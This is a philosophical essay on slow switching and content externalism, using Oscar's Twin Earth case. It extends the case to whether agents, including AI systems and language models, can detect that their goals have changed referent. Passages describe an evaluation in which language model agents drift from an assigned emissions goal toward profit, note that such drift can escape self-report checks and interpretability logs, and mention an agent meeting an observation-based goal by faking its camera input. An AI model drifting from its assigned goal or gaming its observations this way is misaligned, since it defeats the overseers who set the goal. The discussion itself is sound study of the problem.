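Other philosophers accept that Oscar equivocates but deny that reflection alone could ever guarantee against this. Faria argues that even the simplest inferences depend on facts about the world. Suppose a man pets a friendly golden retriever in a neighbor's yard, and two days later sees a restless one there. He concludes that a dog in the neighborhood is both friendly and restless. But the neighbor breeds retrievers, and the two dogs were brothers, Harry and Barry. The man's thoughts seemed to have the form "a is friendly, a is restless", but they actually had the form "a is friendly, b is restless", and he could not have discovered this by logic alone.

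In *Logical Luck* (1998), Roy Sorensen had compared such mistakes to what philosophers call moral luck. If two equally reckless drivers run a red light and only one hits a child, most people judge that driver more harshly, although the difference was out of the drivers' control. Sorensen and Faria think that rationality can depend on luck too. In his 1992 article, Boghossian compared the traveler with someone whose word refers to the same thing each time, and called it "implausible in the extreme" that they differ in their capacity to reason. Sorensen and Faria can agree that the capacity is the same and still hold that bad luck leads one of them into a mistake, just as a gust of wind can make one of two equally skilled archers miss.

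According to de Sá Pereira, Sorensen also distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic equivocation. He illustrates the intrinsic kind with an old textbook argument: the end of a thing is its perfection, death is the end of life, so death is the perfection of life. Anyone who knows English can find the mistake by considering what "end" means. The extrinsic kind depends on the speaker's situation. For example, someone might say "it is hot here", move without noticing, say "it is humid here", and conclude that it is hot and humid here. Even opponents of externalism must admit that people can make this mistake, so Sorensen concludes that undetectable equivocation is not a special problem for externalists.

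Boghossian can accept these examples and still insist that "water" is different. He explains why in *Reply to Otero* (2014), which responds to Pérez Otero's argument in *Boghossian's Inference Argument against Content Externalism Reversed* (2014) that the problem threatens every theory of content and that externalists have better answers to it than their opponents do. Boghossian agrees that every theory faces the problem but says that names were never his main concern. We don't call someone irrational if she sees the same apple twice and believes of it both that it is wholesome and that it isn't. If only names caused trouble, externalists could likewise ignore them when judging how well people reason. They couldn't ignore general terms such as "water", because there would be almost no reasoning left to judge.

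This is a good answer to the examples about dogs and places, but it doesn't show that general terms are transparent. Externalists who already think that "water" can change its referent unnoticed will expect the word to cause the same kind of mistake. But they have to explain how Oscar differs from someone who reasons carelessly. Faria starts from the difference between excusable and inexcusable ignorance. By stipulation, the traveler in a slow-switching story can't discover the difference between the planets, whereas a man who jumps to conclusions about dogs could have asked his neighbor how many there were.

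An externalist can also deny that invalid reasoning must be bad reasoning, as Mikkel Gerken does in *Conceptual Equivocation and Warrant by Reasoning* (2011). He rejects the principle that reasoning from justified premises can justify its conclusion only if it is valid. People's ability to reason is fallible, and he thinks that using it can justify a belief even when it fails. On this view, Oscar can be justified in believing that there is water in both lakes, although his argument is invalid and the belief is false.

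Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye also deny that rational people can always avoid simple fallacies by reflection. In *Seven Puzzles of Thought* (2012), they compare the traveler to someone who hears that all reindeer have four legs and that Rudolph is a reindeer, and concludes that Rudolph has four legs. Unknown to the hearer, "Rudolph" in the conclusion refers to a human. The hearer isn't irrational, because they had good reason to assume that the name referred to the same individual both times.

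Boghossian asks what this assumption consists in. If it is a belief about one's own concepts, then people who have never thought about concepts don't have it. The belief would also contain concepts, and the same question would arise about whether those are the same from one use to the next. Sainsbury and Tye later said that the traveler treats the two uses as the same without having any belief about them, and is rational to do so because he has no reason for doubt. Boghossian objects that careless people do this too. A television pundit once said, "I used to be on welfare and food stamps and no one helped me." The pundit treated these claims as consistent, and apparently nothing had made him doubt that they were, but he wasn't justified.

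The obvious reply is that the pundit could have found his mistake by thinking about what welfare is, whereas Oscar could think about water for years without finding his. Boghossian says this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether it makes sense for sameness of concepts to be hidden from reflection. But someone with independent reasons for externalism and the addition view is entitled to assume that it does, and can use the reply to keep the distinction between ignorance and irrationality. The reply will not persuade anyone who thinks transparency is part of what it is to have a concept.

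Burge has more at stake here than other externalists because he argued that people are entitled to judgments about their own minds on the ground that critical reasoning depends on those judgments. Sorgiovanni (2015) points out in *Reconciling Content-Externalism and Self-Knowledge* that Burge takes a person's reasons to be rational relations between her mental states. If a slow switch can hide whether one belief follows from another, Oscar may know each of his beliefs without being able to know whether one is a reason for the other. Burge's claim that memory carries one content through an argument is supposed to prevent this, so he can't easily give up that claim and say that Oscar was unlucky.

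In *Externalism and Inference* (1992), and again in his reply to Pérez Otero, Boghossian himself suggests judging rationality by something narrower than the contents externalists describe. Individuated this way, Oscar's thoughts about water all contain the same element, and Boghossian says that the Pavarotti inference then counts as valid in a correspondingly narrow sense. This would explain why Oscar seems to reason as well as anyone else. Boghossian admits that the approach has its own problems. One is that the argument about the two lakes would presumably count as valid too, although it leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

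## Whether an agent can tell that its goals have changed their referent

Some of Oscar's goals are about water too. Suppose that a few weeks before the move, he resolved to keep the water in the lake behind his house clean. On Twin Earth, there is a matching lake of XYZ behind a matching house. Oscar keeps that lake clean for the next forty years, and at t2 he believes he has kept his resolution.

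Oscar may be wrong simply because he has looked after the wrong lake. If his resolution is still about the lake on Earth, he hasn't been near it since he was thirty. But the resolution is also about a liquid, which raises a separate difficulty. To isolate that difficulty, let "the lake" refer at t2 to the lake Oscar can see, and suppose he counts its water as clean only if the lake contains almost nothing but water.

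### What would fulfil the resolution

If the twater concept has replaced the old one, Oscar's resolution at t2 is to keep the lake's twater clean, and he has succeeded. If the resolution still contains his old concept, he has failed, because the lake contains no water. If he has one blended concept that covers both liquids, he has succeeded.

If a ship from Earth leaked H2O from its tanks until a tenth of the lake was H2O, nobody could see or taste the difference, but it would affect whether Oscar had kept his resolution.

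| What "water" refers to in the resolution | Lake of pure XYZ | Lake that is one tenth H2O |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ only | Kept | Not kept, because the H2O is an impurity |
| H2O only | Not kept | Not kept, because most of the lake is an impurity |
| Either liquid | Kept | Kept |

On the addition view, Oscar has both concepts, so we also have to ask which one his resolution contains. Gibbons would look at what caused the resolution. If Oscar remembers the promise he made on Earth and acts on it, the resolution probably contains the old concept. But if he renews the resolution every spring while looking at the lake, the renewed one probably contains the twater concept. He would then have two resolutions while believing he had one, and he would be keeping only one of them.

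### A bottle of water and a stolen diamond

It may seem absurd that a goal could depend on a difference nobody can detect, and Woodling (2016), in *Externalist Thought Experiments and Directions of Fit*, uses this reaction to object to the usual case for externalism. A traveler arrives on Twin Earth with a bottle of H2O. After the twater concept has replaced his old one, he wants a drink of what he calls "water" and drinks from the bottle. The replacement view implies that his desire is still unfulfilled, because only XYZ could fulfil it, but Woodling finds it obvious that he got what he wanted.

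Woodling thinks philosophers missed this problem because they tested externalism on beliefs. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is a demand that the world fit it. Externalists could restrict their view to beliefs, but then they couldn't explain simple actions. The traveler would want water but believe that twater comes out of the kitchen tap, and so would have no reason to go to the kitchen.

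Externalists can also say that the traveler has two desires. Drinking from the bottle fulfils his desire to quench his thirst but not his desire for "water". Woodling replies that even if someone told the traveler everything about the two liquids, he would still say he had got what he wanted. Woodling suggests that people who want water are often just thinking of a clear, nearly tasteless liquid, and that what they are thinking of depends on their interests.

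An externalist who accepts the addition view can agree that the bottle fulfils the desire, if the desire contains the old concept. Woodling answers that such an externalist can no longer rely on Twin Earth alone. The original story moves directly from what "water" means on each planet to what each man thinks, but on the addition view we have to look at the context of each thought. Woodling acknowledges that this doesn't show that externalism is false.

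Thirst is also an unusual case, because both liquids quench it equally well. In *Externalism, Inclusion, and Knowledge of Content*, Moya describes a desire for which hidden differences matter. A man saves for years to buy a diamond, which he displays at home. A thief replaces it with a zircon that the owner can't tell from the original. From then on, zircon causes most of his "diamond" thoughts. If that were enough to change what they are about, his belief that he owns a "diamond" would eventually become true, and his desire to own one would be fulfilled. Moya finds this plainly wrong, because the man wanted a diamond and no longer has one.

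The two examples seem to conflict, since Woodling's traveler gets what he wants from a substitute and Moya's collector does not. But the traveler would not mind learning the truth, whereas the collector would feel cheated. This suggests that Oscar's case depends on what he cared about when he made his resolution. If he wanted a pleasant place to swim, XYZ serves as well as H2O. If he wanted to protect that particular body of water, cleaning up a different liquid on a different planet does not achieve that.

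Moya uses the diamond to argue that Oscar's concepts don't switch at all. On his account, a word gets its meaning from the samples people use to teach it. Someone who has learned a word keeps deferring to those samples, and to the community that taught it, unless they have a positive reason to do otherwise. Oscar learned "water" from samples of H2O and hasn't relearned it, so his resolution is still about H2O.

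One can object that the collector still lives among people who use "diamond" correctly. Moya therefore imagines that he has moved to a country where, unknown to him, people use "diamond" for zircon and "zircon" for diamonds. His new neighbors would agree that he owns a "diamond". But if he learned how they use the words, and still didn't know about the theft, he would start telling them he owned a "zircon". Moya takes this to show that he had been deferring to his old community all along. The example is less convincing for someone like Oscar, who has spent more of his life with the new liquid than with the old one. Moya accepts that if a child moved while still learning the word "water", the word would come to mean water or twater.

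If Moya is right, Oscar still has the goal he had at thirty but has done nothing to achieve it for forty years. On the replacement view, he has achieved his goal, but it isn't the one he set himself. He would feel equally pleased with the lake either way.

### "I still want what I wanted"

Suppose a friend asks Oscar at t2 whether his aims have changed, and he says, "I still want what I wanted at thirty." On the replacement view, this is false in the same way as his memory of thinking that water was delicious, because it attributes to his younger self a desire about twater. If he now has a blended concept, he attributes to his younger self a desire about either liquid, when that earlier desire was about H2O. On the addition view, his answer is true if his present desire contains the old concept and false if it contains the new one.

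In all of these cases, he would say with the same confidence that he still wants what he wanted before. He uses one word for both desires, remembers no change of mind, and finds nothing to suggest that the desires differ. Burge's guarantee doesn't help him, because a judgment about what one wants is not self-verifying, and this judgment also compares a present desire with a past one.

Moya grants that it would be too much to expect the traveler to identify which of his thoughts are about water and which are about twater. But he thinks it is reasonable to require that the traveler not mistake one for the other. If Oscar's concepts have changed, he fails this weaker requirement too. On Moya's own theory he passes it, because his concepts have stayed the same. But Oscar can't find out which theory of reference is true by examining his goals, so he would have no way to check his sentence even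 if Moya's theory made it true.

### When the world model changes instead

Oscar has nothing to check partly because his beliefs about the world haven't changed. An agent's goals and plans depend on its world model, its internal description of what exists and how it behaves. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes an agent that never sees the state of the world directly. It receives observations with only part of the information about that state, and it uses a world model to predict what its actions will do. The world may not behave as the model predicts, as when a delivery drone's map mislabels the streets below it.

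A slow switch changes the state of the world but not the agent's observations. Every prediction Oscar makes about the lake still comes true, so he has no reason to revise his model. Because the model is the same before and after the move, comparing the two versions would not reveal the switch.

By contrast, an agent that revises its world model can notice that its goal's referent is in question. Suppose that at seventy Oscar takes a chemistry course and learns that there are two clear, drinkable liquids, H2O and XYZ, where his model had contained only one. He may not know which of them he resolved to keep clean, but he can see that the question arises, because he can compare his old beliefs with his new ones.

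Peter de Blanc studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), where he uses "ontology" for what this report calls a world model. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its model with a quantum one, the new model may not include atoms. The agent then has an ontological crisis, because its goal no longer has a clear meaning in the model it plans with.

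One way to avoid the crisis is to define an agent's goals entirely by its observations, since the range of possible observations stays the same whatever the agent believes. Such a goal would also survive a slow switch. Oscar would resolve to keep having the experience of a clean lake, and he can do that on either planet. But de Blanc rejects this approach because people who build agents usually want them to change the world, and the signals an agent receives are only a proxy for such changes. The agent might meet this kind of goal just as well by putting a picture of a clean lake in front of its camera.

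### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc instead proposes a way of translating the goal. He assumes that it takes the form of a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The agent needs a map that says, for each state s in the new model, how probable it is that s corresponds to each state r in the old one. The utility of s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

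U_new(s) = Σ_r P(r | s) × U_old(r)

The agent finds a good map by comparing the two models' predictions. It translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts there what some action would do, and translates the result back. This should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The agent also runs this test in the opposite direction, using a second map from the old model to the new one, and checks that the two models predict similar observations. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total.

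He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the agent should still go to the right end, as one would expect.

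The new middle position has no obvious counterpart in the old corridor. Under the map, it corresponded to the old second position with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the third position, with utility 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the new middle position would have had utility 0.496. The new fourth position, which the map matched to the old third, would have had utility 1.

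De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states, it takes too much computation for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions don't change.

De Blanc's method also can't distinguish water from twater. Suppose the old model contains one state in which the lake is clean, and the new model splits this into a clean lake of H2O and a clean lake of XYZ. The two new states lead to the same observations, and every action has the same effects in both. If a map matches only the H2O lake to the old clean lake, swapping the two liquids gives a map that matches only the XYZ lake and predicts exactly as well. De Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference, so the programmers' label "water" on one of them doesn't help. The method therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer H2O. If it matches both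 new states equally well to the old one, as seems natural, the agent ends up with a blended goal that either liquid would fulfil.

In Oscar's original case, in which he never learns chemistry, the method would detect no problem. His models before and after the move have the same structure, so the best map matches each state to itself and the goal carries over perfectly. De Blanc expects the two models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality, but in a slow switch they do so even though one describes Earth and the other Twin Earth.

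### What evidence can do

An agent that can't detect the change by examining its goals might still detect it by examining the world. Suppose Oscar hears about the secret operatives and works out that there is a 1 percent chance they have moved him. How should his experience of the lake affect this estimate?

Evidence changes a probability only when it is more likely on one hypothesis than on the other, so an experience that Oscar would be equally likely to have on either planet should not change his estimate of the probability that he has moved. If 100 of 10,000 people in his position have moved, and all 10,000 look at a lake and see what looks like water, those who have moved are still 1 percent of the people who had that experience. Forty more years of looking at lakes would not change that figure.

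Suppose Oscar has a test for H2O. It gives the result "not H2O" for 95 percent of twater samples and, by mistake, for 5 percent of water samples. If all 10,000 people use it, 95 of the 100 who have moved will get this result, and so will 495 of the 9,900 who haven't. So only about 16 percent of the 590 people who get this result have moved. The test is quite accurate, but most people who get this result are still on Earth because so few have moved.

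If the 590 repeat the test, about 90 of the 95 who have moved will get the same result, and so will about 25 of the 495 who haven't. Someone who gets it twice should therefore be about 78 percent sure that they have moved. If Oscar's only test had given the result "H2O", the probability that he had moved would have fallen from 1 percent to about 1 in 1,900.

The second result counts for this much only if the two tests are independent. If a bad batch of chemicals gives the wrong result every time, repeating the test with the same batch adds no evidence, and Oscar should stay at about 16 percent.

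Even with conclusive evidence that he has moved, Oscar could not conclude from it alone that his goal has changed. The test would give the same result on his first morning on Twin Earth, when his word "water" still refers to H2O. He also needs to know how long he has been there and to have a theory of reference. If he is 78 percent sure that he has moved, and thinks a move of this length is as likely as not to have changed his concept, he should be only about 39 percent sure that it has changed.

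### Anchors to the old referent

The test also works only if it was calibrated against the right liquid. If Oscar buys a kit labelled "water test" from a shop on Twin Earth, its makers will have calibrated it against XYZ, so it will correctly show that the lake contains what people there call "water". To find out whether the lake contains what he resolved to keep clean, he needs something that connects the test to the liquid he knew before the move.

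The bottle in Woodling's story could do this. If the traveler keeps some of the H2O, he can run the same test on it and on liquid from the lake and see whether the results differ. He doesn't need to know what either liquid is called or made of, but he does need to know that the sample dates from before the move. If the operative emptied the bottle and refilled it from a tap on Twin Earth, the two liquids will match and give him false reassurance.

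A written note is easier to keep than a bottle but less reliable. Suppose Oscar wrote "keep the water clean" on a card at thirty and reads it every morning. At t2 he may read "water" in its new sense, as he might in his old diary. It would then seem to him that he is pursuing the goal he wrote down, when he is reading his new goal into the old words. Writing "H2O" instead would help only as long as the chemical terms kept their referents.

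He could write down a procedure and its result instead of naming the liquid. For example, an electric current splits water into two gases, with twice as much of one as of the other. If XYZ behaves differently, and the words for gases, currents and numbers mean the same on both planets, someone who reads the note on Twin Earth can follow the procedure and notice the difference.

Oscar could also describe the liquid by its part in a past event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "the stuff I mixed with gin many years ago" describes H2O even if we interpret Oscar's words as his neighbors on Twin Earth would. Similarly, he could resolve to protect "the liquid that was in the lake on the day I made this resolution". This description picks out H2O, even if "liquid" is his only word for it, as long as he remembers that day and not a day on Twin Earth.

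Such a description can keep the goal fixed without helping Oscar tell whether he is achieving it. He would look at the lake on Twin Earth and assume that it still contained the liquid from that day. The learning samples and the home community in Moya's theory have the same limitation. They may determine what Oscar's goal is about, but he would need an actual sample, or a test set up with one, to find out that he was looking after something else.

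### Reading a system's goals from the inside

Researchers can often examine an artificial system much more closely than anyone could examine Oscar. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's goals, judgments and degrees of confidence. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning the game, 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move would win it, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers uses "goal" in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind, so even a thermostat has the goal of reaching a set temperature.

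Researchers can know almost everything about the computations inside such a system, but Chalmers notes that if externalism is true, this may not be enough to work out what its goals are about. A system on Earth and its double on Twin Earth could perform identical computations while one has a goal about H2O and the other about XYZ. The same applies to a single system moved from one planet to the other. Even a complete and accurate log of everything inside it might not show that the referent had changed.

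Chalmers suggests that researchers could use facts about the surroundings to help interpret the system, though it isn't obvious in advance how to specify those facts, and he notes that some may be unknown. Researchers would also have to decide which surroundings count. Chalmers describes some theories on which an internal state represents whatever it reliably correlated with while the system was learning, and others that give more weight to what it correlates with now. If a system learned on Earth and now operates on Twin Earth, these two kinds of theory could imply different answers about whether its goal has changed.

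Chalmers's other suggestion is to record only narrow content, which doesn't depend on anything outside the system. He believes that every mental state has narrow content as well as wide content, and that narrow content may be enough for many interpretive purposes. When facts about the surroundings are missing, one could write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water" and usually lose little explanatory power.

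Describing goals narrowly works well for predicting behavior. Oscar's narrow goal explains why he picks litter out of the lake behind his house, whichever planet he is on. But "the clear liquid around here" applies to H2O before the move and to XYZ afterwards, so a log in these terms would contain the same entry throughout. If the person who set the goal wanted to protect the lake on Earth, they could not tell from the log that the system had stopped protecting it.

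Asking the system about its goals has the same limitation. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, gave models a goal in their instructions and asked them after long interactions what their goal was. In one task, a model might begin with the goal of reducing an investment portfolio's emissions and later say that it was trying to maximize profits. The evaluation classified each answer as the original goal, a competing goal or a mixture of the two. This can detect a change in goal if the model describes the new goal in different words. But a model whose word "emissions" had changed its referent would pass, because it would still state its goal in the original words.

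In many current systems, it isn't clear where the goal is. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that developers now combine language models with external memory, search and other tools, and ask which part of such a system has representational content. It might be the model, a planning module or the temporary state of the whole system. If the goal is a sentence in a file that the model rereads at every step, the file resembles Oscar's card. The sentence could stay the same and still come to be about something else.

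### Whether a language model's words refer at all

A language model's goals can change their referent only if its words have referents. Many researchers doubt that they do, because a model that has learned only from text has never encountered water or anything else its words are supposed to be about.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer this doubt with the same externalist ideas that give rise to slow switching. In their example, a student called Luke reads a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with a theorem of Gödel's. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, although he has never met Peano and knows nothing true about his work. His words refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks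 would not refer to anyone. The text a language model learns from also has a history connecting it to people and things. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer, but they don't claim to have settled whether the model belongs to the relevant community.

According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch took a similar view in 2025, arguing that language models can inherit the reference of at least names and some general terms from the text they learn from. The paper objects that this connects a model's words to earlier human uses but doesn't explain how the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, come to be about anything.

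*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag 2025) argues that a word's history is not enough to determine what it refers to. Every sample of H2O contains oxygen, so everything in the history of "water" that involves H2O also involves oxygen. The history alone therefore can't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Ostertag adds that on Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Language models' words may still refer if the models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but Ostertag thinks Mandelkern and Linzen's shortcut fails.

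In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further and deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. Their example is "There is something in the boot", which is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. They say the speaker's intention determines which variety the speaker is using. Without such an intention, nothing would determine what a model's sentence means, even if British and Canadian readers could both make good use of it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once and that this could leave the reference of its words indeterminate, but they think the same is true of people to a lesser degree.

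If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a language model's goals can't undergo a slow switch, because the words that state them never had referents. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a switch is possible, but it would happen differently from Oscar's. The model's words would get their referents from the history of the text it had learned from, so moving the computer to Twin Earth would presumably change nothing by itself. The switch would come from further training on text by people who use "water" for XYZ. After enough of it, the model could state its goal in the same words, but they might refer to a different liquid.
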